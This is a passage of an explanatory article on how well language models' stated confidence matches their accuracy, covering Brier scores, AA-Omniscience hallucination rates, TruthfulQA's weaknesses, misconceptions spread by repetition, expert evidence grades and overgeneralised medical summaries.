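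This baseline is less informative than it looks, because it is the score of a model that is right only a quarter of the time, and all of the models were right more than half of the time. As with the trivia test, a fairer comparison is $a(1-a)$, the score a model with accuracy $a$ would get by always giving $a$ as its confidence. The table's last column shows this score for seven of the models and the volunteer.

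| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score at constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
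| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 scored slightly worse than the random-guessing baseline, but its confidence was still informative, since stating 67% every time would have given it a worse score of 0.220. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worse than the random-guessing baseline and far worse than it would have by stating 55% every time.

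Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini got more questions right, while Claude's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Claude used the whole confidence scale, and it was right more often when it gave higher numbers. If anything, Claude was too cautious, with average confidence below its accuracy in all four categories. This is evidence that hard questions don't always make models overconfident.

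Flash-Lite's confidence clustered near 25% and above 80%, but its accuracy was hardly higher in the upper group. The Brier score penalizes this heavily. A wrong answer at 95% confidence adds a penalty of 0.90, almost five times the average penalty for a random guess at 25%, while a wrong answer at 60% adds 0.36. Most of the penalty came from spatial and word-lookup questions, on which Flash-Lite was severely overconfident. On unknowable questions it was slightly underconfident. Its confidence apparently dropped when a question was unanswerable in principle, but not when the model merely lacked the answer to an ordinary-looking question, which is the case that matters for obscure facts.

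The stronger models were underconfident on unknowable questions too, perhaps partly because the prompt told them that 25 means "guessing randomly among the 4 options". A model with no record of the kiosk may therefore write 25 even if it picks one of the more likely colours.

This underconfidence worsens the Brier score only slightly. If a model was right 40% of the time on such questions (an invented figure) but always gave 25% as its confidence, its expected score would be 0.2625, against 0.24 if it gave 40%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider underconfidence preferable to overconfidence for most uses, which seems right, since low stated confidence at least discourages people from relying on a guess.

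The differences at the top of the ranking are too small to be meaningful. The gap between the two leading models and the volunteer is 0.002, while the models' Brier scores varied by 0.006 and 0.012 from run to run. The questions were all written by one person, and the human score also comes from only one person. The scores of OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models also depend on how the researchers handled refusals. These models declined a number of word-lookup questions, mostly on copyright grounds, and the researchers counted each refusal as a random guess at 25%, which carries no penalty for a confident wrong answer.

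Larger models did better than smaller ones within each generation, and GPT-5 did better with standard (0.117) or high (0.121) reasoning effort than with low effort (0.141). Newer models did not always do better. Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the test, did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models.

### Abstaining is not the same as being calibrated

A model can also deal with an obscure question by not answering it. Wei and colleagues suggested scoring this with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and a penalty for a wrong one. With a penalty of $\lambda$ and a probability $p$ of being right, a model gains by answering only if

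$$p-\lambda(1-p)>0,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A penalty of 9 makes it worth answering only above 90%, and a penalty of 1 only above 50%.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, used the penalty of 1 for incorrect answers in *AA-Omniscience*. An automated system drew 6,000 difficult questions from authoritative sources on subjects such as law, health and software. The models could not use search and were told to answer only if confident. A grading model marked each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.

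They also report a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is not the share of answers that are wrong. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partially correct}+\text{not attempted}}$$

How often a model answers wrongly when it should have abstained depends on both its calibration and its threshold for answering. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is given 100 questions and is 90% sure of 40 answers, 60% sure of another 40 and 10% sure of the last 20. It would get about 38 wrong if it answered every question, but only about 4 wrong if it answered just those it was 90% sure of.

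| When the model answers | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 62 | 38 | 0 | 100% | 24 |
| Above 50% confidence | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 40 |
| Above 80% confidence | 36 | 4 | 60 | 6% | 32 |

Confidence is equally well calibrated in every row, but the hallucination rate ranges from 6% to 100%. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, however bad its calibration. Its net score would also be zero, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025, because only three scored above zero.

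Two models from that first round show that a more accurate model can also have a higher hallucination rate. GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. These figures imply that GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions and Haiku to about 22%.

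Haiku made fewer false statements than GPT-5 because it answered fewer questions. Excluding partially correct answers, about 42% of Haiku's answers were right, compared with about 44% of GPT-5's, so a user had no more reason to believe an answer from Haiku. Its tendency to decline is still an advantage if a system can look up the questions it doesn't answer.

### Newer models on AA-Omniscience

Comparisons between successive models show whether a change in the hallucination rate comes from caution or from something better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% on the original test, against 65.4% for Fable 5, but Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. The net scores were level. Working back from the percentages, Fable 5.1 gave correct answers to 1.8% more of the questions and wrong answers to another 1.8%. It was as if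 the newer model had answered a few more questions and been right on half of them. (Anthropic's servers pass some questions flagged for safety to other Claude models, so a few of the answers may not be Fable's own.)

According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was 4 points higher. Astra must have known more of the facts as well as being more cautious, because a model that only declines more questions loses some lucky or half-remembered answers, which lowers its accuracy. These results don't show whether its stated confidence would be better calibrated.

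Scores had by then risen far above the first round's top score of 39%, and Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a harder version in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy, along with 600 that it had published, and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable. Because the company removed easy questions, the error rates describe questions picked for their difficulty, not what a typical user would ask.

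Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first at maximum effort on the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The lowest hallucination rates are 4%, for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, and 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

Fable's figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. These are part of the 21% it did not answer correctly, so its hallucination rate must be between 51% and 63%, depending on rounding. Gemini 4 Carbon answered at most about 4% of the questions wrong. But it must also have answered fewer correctly than Fable, at most about 66%, because with so few errors, a higher accuracy would have put its net score in the top three.

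When Fable 5.2 did not know an answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Yet about 87% of the answers it gave were right, excluding partially correct ones. Users cannot work out from the hallucination rate which answers are in the wrong 13%. The model would have to state lower confidence in those answers, and AA-Omniscience does not score stated confidence.

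## Popular misconceptions

Unlike obscure facts, popular misconceptions appear often in the training text, sometimes more often than the truth. Repetition makes a model rightly confident about the capital of France, so it could also make the model confident that a myth is true.

Recent assistants reject most famous myths when asked about them directly. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, gave four models 50 statements from popular psychology, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, and asked whether each was true or false. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 22% and GPT-4o 24%. The people in the comparison data accepted more than half. Every statement on the list counts as false, so a model that always answered "false" would get a perfect score. The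 test also doesn't measure how confident the models were in the myths they accepted, and most of the evidence on that comes from an older set of questions.

### TruthfulQA and its weaknesses

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and GPT-3 wrongly answered that you may develop arthritis.

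The researchers tested their first questions several times each on the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They used what they had learned to write another 380, which they didn't test on the model. An answer counts as truthful if it contains no false claims, so "I don't know" counts. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions and a human volunteer on 94%.

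Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Lin and colleagues suggested that larger models learn the training text better, including the falsehoods people often repeat.

As with SimpleQA, though, how the questions were selected could by itself have made the largest GPT-3 look worse than the smaller versions. Two checks suggest that this was not the main cause. GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, even though it was not used to select the questions. And when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense, larger models did better than smaller ones, so strange phrasing was probably not the problem either.

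The trend did not last. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post by the test's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest. Scores seem to rise with size even among base models. Assistants still do much better than base models of similar general ability, which the post attributes to post-training.

High scores on TruthfulQA have become harder to interpret. An outside checker disagreed with 7% of a sample of 100 answers, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of those disagreements were the checker's mistakes. *HalluLens* (2025) also notes that some reference answers are wrong or outdated. When a model scores close to human level, a few bad reference answers could account for much of its remaining error.

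Models may also have been trained on the test questions. *BenchMarker* (2026) found 47% of TruthfulQA online, and across the 12 tests it examined, questions that appear online tended to inflate accuracy. A model could be confident that knuckle-cracking is harmless because its training data included that question and its answer.

The wording of the answers can also sometimes reveal which one is right. The 2025 post introduced a version with two options per question because the older version's wrong options included paraphrases, which could make the right one stand out. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers in the new version, such as their length and the number of negative words. It told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time without using the questions. Negation was the most useful clue, since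 the truth about a myth is often that something does not happen. Removing the most revealing pairs left 476 questions, on which the classifier was right only 52% of the time. On the full set, a model could therefore get some of its score and some of its apparent calibration just by preferring sceptical-sounding answers.

### Misconceptions compared with science questions

Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, compared TruthfulQA with SciQ, a crowdsourced set of science exam questions. They asked leading assistants of the time to answer and give their confidence as either a number or a phrase from a fixed list. They scored the phrases using numerical meanings that GPT-4o had proposed.

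| Model | Confidence given as | SciQ accuracy | SciQ ECE | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Number | 72% | 0.18 | 30% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | Phrase | 73% | 0.07 | 35% | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Number | 69% | 0.24 | 34% | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Phrase | 66% | 0.06 | 33% | 0.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Number | 72% | 0.22 | 27% | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Phrase | 68% | 0.17 | 34% | 0.28 |

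On SciQ, calibration was good for GPT-4o and Claude when they expressed confidence in phrases, and fairly poor for all three models when they used numbers. It was worse on TruthfulQA in every row. If the models were overconfident across the whole scale, their average confidence is again accuracy plus ECE. On that assumption, GPT-4o's average numerical confidence fell from about 90% on SciQ to 82% on TruthfulQA, while its accuracy fell by 42 points. Claude's and Gemini's each fell by about 17 points, while accuracy fell by 35 points for Claude and 45 for Gemini.

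Accuracy of about 30% is suspiciously low, though. The 2025 post puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet close to human level on the two-option version. Choosing between two answers is easier than writing one, but the marking probably matters as well. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare each answer with a list of correct ones, and it may have rejected true answers that were not on the list. For marking errors to explain all of GPT-4o's overconfidence, about 74% of the answers marked wrong would have to be true:

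$$\frac{0.82-0.30}{1-0.30}\approx 0.74$$

That seems too many, so the overconfidence was probably real but smaller than the table suggests.

Lenient marking can mislead in the other direction, by making underconfidence look like overconfidence about myths. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.046 on TriviaQA and 0.386 on TruthfulQA. It also reports an average error rate of 0.001 on TruthfulQA, taken as the model goes from answering only its most confident questions to answering all of them. The marker must have accepted nearly every answer, so the large ECE there reflects underconfidence and provides little evidence about misconceptions.

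Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because nobody has to judge a paraphrase. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) used them to compare TruthfulQA with ARC, a set of science questions. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both sets. Larger models were better calibrated only because their accuracy was closer to that range.

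The study also calculated the temperature that would best correct each model's confidence. For Qwen2.5 7B it was 0.97 on ARC, which is almost no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. If we treat "right" and "wrong" as two options, a temperature of 8.94 turns a confidence of 90% into 56%. For Gemma 3 4B the temperatures were 3.24 on ARC and 57.8 on TruthfulQA, which turn 90% into 66% and 51% respectively. These small models were about as confident on questions about myths as on science questions, although their answers about myths deserved much less confidence. The strongest current assistants may well do better.

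### How one repeated error can affect every measure

TruthfulQA includes the question "What happens if you smash a mirror?" The smallest GPT-3 model gave an uninformative answer, "You smash a mirror." A larger one answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces. The largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, which is false by the test's standard of literal truth but is a good prediction of what people write about broken mirrors.

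Suppose 80% of the training passages about broken mirrors say that breaking one brings bad luck (an invented figure), and a base model has learned this frequency perfectly. The token probability of the superstition is then about 80%. About 80 of 100 sampled answers will also mention bad luck, because sampling draws from the same probabilities. Sample agreement is in effect an estimate of token probability with paraphrases grouped together. P(True) is measured with a separate question and could differ, but it is likely to be high as well if nearly all the training text about broken mirrors repeats the superstition.

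Agreement among the measures is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Imagine three independent witnesses, each right 80% of the time, who all say yes to a question that was a toss-up beforehand. The odds in favour are

$$4\times4\times4=64\ \text{to}\ 1,$$

or about 98%. If all three are repeating the same book, they count as one witness, and the odds are only 4 to 1. When the book contains a popular myth, even those odds are too generous.

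Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, measured three kinds of confidence on the same question sets. These are the expected calibration errors for GPT-3.5:

| Measure | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample agreement | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True) | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Stated confidence | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |

All three measures got worse together, as the argument from repetition predicts. However, low accuracy or harsh marking on TruthfulQA would also raise all three, and the averages don't show whether the measures failed on the same questions. Meyer and colleagues found unanimous wrong answers on trivia, which is more direct evidence that sampling can miss a shared misconception. The ECE of GPT-3.5's stated confidence on TruthfulQA fell somewhat, to 0.203, when Tian and colleagues had it give four guesses with a probability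 for each.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) show in *Layer of Truth* that repetition can cause such errors. They gave small Qwen2.5 models further training on passages about 52 simple facts and varied the share of passages that contained a plausible false answer. The models came to prefer the false answer in 5 to 9% of cases when 10% of passages were false, 27 to 33% when half were, and over 55% when at least 90% were. The share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25 to 35%, so the false answers mostly replaced correct ones and the models showed no more doubt than before. For example, a model that had known that hockey players hit a puck switched to "ball", both when asked directly and in a true/false question. The study did not measure calibration, and training only on these passages is much more concentrated than meeting a myth among billions of web pages.

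Outside the laboratory, the evidence is only correlational. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born, and used Wikipedia to estimate how familiar each answer was. For films and songs, all six models gave a wrong answer higher token probability if it often appeared in the same articles as the subject of the question. The effect was no weaker in larger Qwen2.5 models. It mostly disappeared for basketball players, perhaps because players and cities rarely appear together. ChatGPT's wrong answers were typically better known than the right ones for songs and birthplaces, but not for films, where the typical wrong director had pages in 5 language editions of Wikipedia, against 21 for the right one.

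Repetition within a prompt has less consistent effects. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) found that in simulated news feeds, Gemma 3 4B rated repeated claims as more true, while GPT-5 nano was mildly sceptical of repeated content.

### Famous and little-known misconceptions

The argument from repetition leaves out corrections, which people also repeat. Many pages that mention the bad luck from a broken mirror call it a superstition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 pages repeat a famous myth and 3,000 debunk it. Only a quarter of the pages then support the myth. If 19 local-history websites have copied a wrong date from one another and one website corrects it, the error is far rarer than the myth but has 95% support. The little-known error could therefore be the harder test of a model's confidence, provided that 19 pages are enough for the model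 to learn it.

Models seem to have learned both sides of famous myths. Koopman and Zuccon had a model write a passage for or against each myth and put the passage in the prompt. With passages against the myths, three of the four models accepted none of the myths and GPT-4o accepted 8%. With passages in favour, Llama 3.3 accepted 65%, Gemini 51%, GPT-4o 41% and Llama 4 only 4%. The researchers suggest that the training data may contain more refutations than endorsements, but they could not check because most companies keep that data secret.

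*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026), a small study of myths about autism, comes closest to comparing famous and little-known myths. It gave 28 statements to GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and 178 people in Spain. The models did better than people on some widely debunked myths, such as the claim that screen use causes autism. They did worse on claims about social and emotional life, such as the claim that repetitive behaviours serve no purpose. This fits the idea that corrections matter, but the evidence is weak. The researchers sorted the myths only after seeing the results, and the group on which models did worse includes the well-known claim that autistic people have no empathy. The scoring would also make a hedging model look worse than a hedging person, because it counted a model's percentage of agreement as its error rate but counted people as believing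 a myth only if they chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) groups misconceptions by difficulty, not by how well known they are. No published study seems to have tested whether models are more overconfident about little-known misconceptions than about famous ones. Researchers would need to count how often a model's training text repeats each misconception and how often it corrects it, then compare those counts with the model's confidence. This is possible with a fully open model such as OLMo 2, which Koopman and Zuccon recommend for a related experiment that would train a model further on text supporting or refuting particular myths.

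## Scientific and health claims with mixed evidence

Many questions about science and health have no known answer yet, because the trials disagree or the records are too short. Middling confidence is usually right for such claims, but researchers can't check it against a known answer, as they can with popular myths. Most of them instead compare models with experts who have graded the evidence.

### How experts grade evidence

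The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses two scales, confidence and likelihood. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high. According to the guidance reproduced in *ClimateX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023), the panel's authors choose a level by judging the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and how far it agrees. The likelihood scale uses words that stand for probability ranges. For example, "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%.

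Both scales can appear in one sentence. An IPCC report gives 2°C to 5°C as the very likely range for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled, with high confidence in the lower limit and medium confidence in the upper one. "Very likely" is a probability, while the confidence levels describe the evidence behind each limit.

In medicine, a widely used scheme called GRADE rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Cochrane, an international non-profit organisation, uses it in systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the studies on a question. Few treatments reach the top level. In a random sample of 1,567 treatments and other interventions from Cochrane reviews, about 10% had high-certainty evidence on their main outcome, 30% moderate, 34% low and 24% very low, reports McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence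 on health?*

The medical researcher John Ioannidis gives a lower figure of 5.6% in Craig's interview *John Ioannidis*, but it counts only interventions with high-quality evidence of benefit. The other interventions with high-certainty evidence presumably include some that good trials found to be of little use, since a high grade means that the evidence is good, whether or not the treatment works.

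### ClimateX

Lacombe and colleagues collected 8,094 sentences from three IPCC reports published in 2021 and 2022. They removed the confidence label at the end of each sentence and asked models to recover it. They used four confidence levels, leaving out "very low" because it rarely appears in the reports. The test set had 50 low-confidence statements, 100 medium, 100 high and 50 very high.

In a June 2023 test of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Cohere's Command-XL, GPT-4 did best, getting 47% of labels correct after seeing four labelled examples. Three volunteers who weren't scientists scored 36%, and labelling every statement "medium" would have scored 33%.

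The researchers scored the levels from 0 to 3 and averaged each model's ratings to find the direction of the errors. The last column, which is not in the study, shows what random guessing would give.

| Experts' level | Experts' score | GPT-4 | Command-XL | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1.06 | 1.82 | 1.50 |
| Medium | 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| High | 2 | 1.88 | 2.36 | 1.50 |
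| Very high | 3 | 1.98 | 2.55 | 1.50 |

All three models rated low- and medium-confidence statements too high and very-high-confidence statements too low. Lacombe and colleagues describe the first error as overconfidence, but any inaccurate judge will produce this pattern on a scale with two ends, because a mistake about a statement at one end can only move its rating toward the other. GPT-4's average over the whole test was 1.60, close to the experts' 1.50, so it was hardly overconfident overall. Command-XL's average of 2.18 shows a strong upward bias.

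GPT-4's published scores imply that it gave only six of the 300 statements the lowest label, "low", and was right about five. But it still distinguished weakly supported statements from established facts. In a separate check on general factual claims, it gave false ones an average of 0.3 and true ones 1.9. Its ratings of low-confidence climate statements appropriately fell between these averages.

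Some of the models' success may have come from memory. The first of the three reports came out before GPT-3.5's training data ended, and the other two came out afterwards. For each step up the experts' scale, GPT-3.5's average rating rose by 0.44 on the first report but only 0.19 on the later ones. The reports also cover different subjects, so the comparison is not conclusive.

Newer models did little better in a follow-up, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled 48.7% of the statements correctly, and with 300 statements the margin of error is nearly 6 points either way. With web search it got 89.3%, but the IPCC reports are online with their labels, so the model may have found the answers there.

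OpenAI's o3 wrote a short program to label the 300 statements instead of labeling them directly. The program looked for telltale words, such as "suggest" for medium confidence, and scored 40.7%, higher than the volunteers. Evidently, a program can partly predict a statement's grade from its wording, without using any knowledge of the climate.

The follow-up's main claim is that longer reasoning makes models more overconfident. As the researchers raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit from zero to 384 tokens, its confidence ratings went from 6% too high to 21% too high. Its accuracy changed unevenly, peaking at 45.0% with a low limit, falling to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returning to its starting value of 41.7% at the maximum. The researchers varied the limit for only one model, but they saw a similar rise in overconfidence when it predicted how an international cancer agency had graded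 the evidence that various substances and exposures cause cancer.

### Why a mismatch with a grade is not a calibration error

Calibration compares confidence with how often claims are true, which an evidence grade does not measure. Suppose that 60% of the IPCC's low-confidence statements eventually prove true (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one). A model that was 60% confident in each would be perfectly calibrated, but it would look badly overconfident on a scale that counts "low" as 0 and "very high" as 3. The real share could well be above half, because authors usually state the conclusion that the evidence favours, however weakly.

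Strong evidence can also support a false claim. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) uses a list of 395 medical practices, each of which was standard until a trial overturned it. Before the trial, a model that rated the evidence for one of these practices as strong would have matched expert opinion but been wrong about the treatment. The list includes only overturned practices, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens.

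ClimateX results are also harder to interpret because the task is to report the experts' confidence rather than the model's own. A model could assign a statement a high probability and still correctly report that the IPCC has low confidence in it. Researchers could measure calibration on this task by asking the model for the probability that each of its labels is correct. To be calibrated, GPT-4 would have had to give an average probability of about 47%.

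A mismatch with an evidence grade can still be a serious error. If a patient asks about a treatment and a model describes weak evidence as strong, it has misdescribed the research, even if the treatment works. But this is a factual error about the evidence, and it needs a different test from calibration.

### Medical grades

Tayebi Arasteh tested whether 22 open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, could grade the strength of the evidence behind clinical claims. Sixteen gave usable answers without being shown examples. Their median accuracy was 22%, slightly worse than guessing among the four grades, and their grades had almost no correlation with the real ones. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states reached 47%. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models' internal states contain information about evidence strength that their answers do not express.

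These results are weaker evidence about the models than they seem. About 96% of the graded claims were findings from single trials, graded by ranking the trials on an automatically computed risk of bias. The models saw only a sentence stating the finding, and a doctor could hardly have worked out the grade from that either. The classifier's 47% is also unimpressive, because always answering "low" would have scored 48.5% on the test claims. Its AUROC of 0.72 shows some ability to tell the grades apart, but a program that used only the words of the claims got 0.79. When trained on two grading schemes and tested on a third, the classifier did no better than chance.

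Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, ran a fairer test by giving the models the studies themselves. They used 100 Cochrane reviews to write 284 questions about whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different. The correct answer could also be that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient.

DeepSeek V3, the best of the 24 models, agreed with the reviewers on 62% of questions. Agreement rose steadily with the GRADE certainty of the evidence. Polzak and colleagues report that every model gave less sceptical answers about low-quality findings than the experts did. This is the most direct support in medicine for the thesis that models do worst in the uncertain middle. But some of the trend may come from the reviewers, because distinguishing "no difference" from "uncertain effect" takes judgement,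 and two teams of experts would probably also disagree more often where the evidence is poor.

### Summaries that drop the limits

A model can also overstate evidence by broadening a claim, even if it states no confidence level. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They checked whether the summaries turned a finding about a specific group into one about people in general, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation.

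A trial found that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug an effective and safe treatment for such patients, without mentioning the doses or the 26 weeks. A claim about all patients and all periods cannot be more probable than the same claim about some of them. If a summary widens the claim but sounds just as certain, readers will be more confident than the study justifies.

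The researchers also had expert summaries of the full articles, written for a medical journal's news service. The odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Because this ratio compares odds, the difference in how often they generalised could be much smaller. For example, if 30% of the expert summaries had contained such a conclusion, the models' rate would be 68%, a little over double.

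The models differed greatly. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table gives the figures for summaries of those abstracts, first with a plain request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
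| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

The instruction worsened the results of every model tested with it except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee report that Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, and they recommend it for this work. This is less reassuring for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because its rate was 40%, twice that of the abstracts. ChatGPT-4.5's rate was 41%, and its difference from the abstracts barely reached statistical significance.

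The measure is also strict about tense, and a change from past to present can count as an overgeneralisation. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of one kind of irregular heartbeat, and the summary was counted because it used "does not". The researchers checked only whether the original had made the wider claims, not whether those claims were justified, so some of the 4,900 summaries may be harmless. The dulaglutide example is more worrying, because a doctor might act on it.

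### Health and fact-checking audits

Tests of whole answers to health questions find many errors, but they seldom measure confidence separately. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, turned 9,107 Cochrane reviews into questions and let AI systems search the web for evidence. A program broke each answer into single facts and compared them with the review. The overall score, F1, combines the share of the system's facts that the review supports with the share of the reviewers' conclusions that the system covers. With the Cochrane reviews blocked, the best of eight systems scored 0.337 out of 1.

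An answer can score low because it was overconfident, but also because it was incomplete or included true facts that the review never mentions. Contradictions are more relevant here. In *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, Jung reports that 50.8% of answers from OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, contained at least one claim that contradicted the review, as did 56.3% from Google's AI Overview and 59.0% from its AI Mode. These products could have found the reviews online.

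Such percentages depend on how much an answer contains. If an answer makes ten claims and each has a 7% chance of contradicting the review (both figures are invented), the chance of at least one contradiction is

$$1-0.93^{10}\approx 52\%$$

The labels are uncertain too. When two doctors independently judged whether a review supported, contradicted or did not support a fact, they agreed only 69% of the time.

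McNeil, the founder of the fact-checking service Metafact, in effect applies the argument about repeated myths to claims that may turn out to be true. The amount of text about a claim reflects its popularity more than the quality of the studies behind it, so a model may sound as sure about a fashionable supplement as about the link between smoking and lung cancer.

McNeil cites a test in which researchers put 50 health questions to five free chatbots. About a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic, compared with about two thirds on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports that one fifth of answers were "highly problematic", apparently in the same test. McNeil notes that the chatbots declined to answer only twice in 250 attempts.

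But every question in that test had a clear answer, so declining to answer was never the right response. The researchers had also worded each question to nudge the chatbot towards a wrong answer. The results fit McNeil's explanation, since accuracy was worse in fields with patchy research and heavy publicity, but they cover only settled questions.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many answers were accurate and that none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. However, several chatbots presented rules that hold in one part of the United Kingdom as if they held everywhere. This error resembles the overgeneralised summaries, except that here the correct limits were on public record. Whether chatbots communicated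 uncertainty was only one part of a wider transparency criterion, and most of the questions were about civic matters such as voter ID and asylum support.

### Whether findings replicate

Replication allows a stricter test than evidence grades do. When a second team repeats a study, the result either holds up or it doesn't, so researchers can check whether findings that a model gives a 40% chance of replicating do so about 40% of the time. A replication can fail by chance even if the original claim is true, so this tests the model's confidence in the replication rather than in the claim itself.

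Good calibration is possible for scientific findings, at least with a statistical method. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) reports that replication probabilities estimated from collections of published results almost exactly matched the share of studies that replicated. Intermediate probabilities about scientific findings can therefore be accurate, even when nobody can say which findings will fail.

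The evidence on language models is thinner. According to *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), forecasts pooled across models can match or approach the accuracy of human crowds, though large studies of crowd forecasts have found systematic calibration problems.

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, did not ask for forecasts. They had models play the participants in 14 behavioural studies and checked whether the simulated answers supported the original finding. Nine of the studies had replicated with real people and five had not. The best model, Mistral 7B, got an F1 score of 77%, where F1 balances missed cases against false alarms. If successful replications were the cases to detect, predicting success every time would have scored

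$$\frac{2\times 9}{2\times 9+5}\approx 78\%$$

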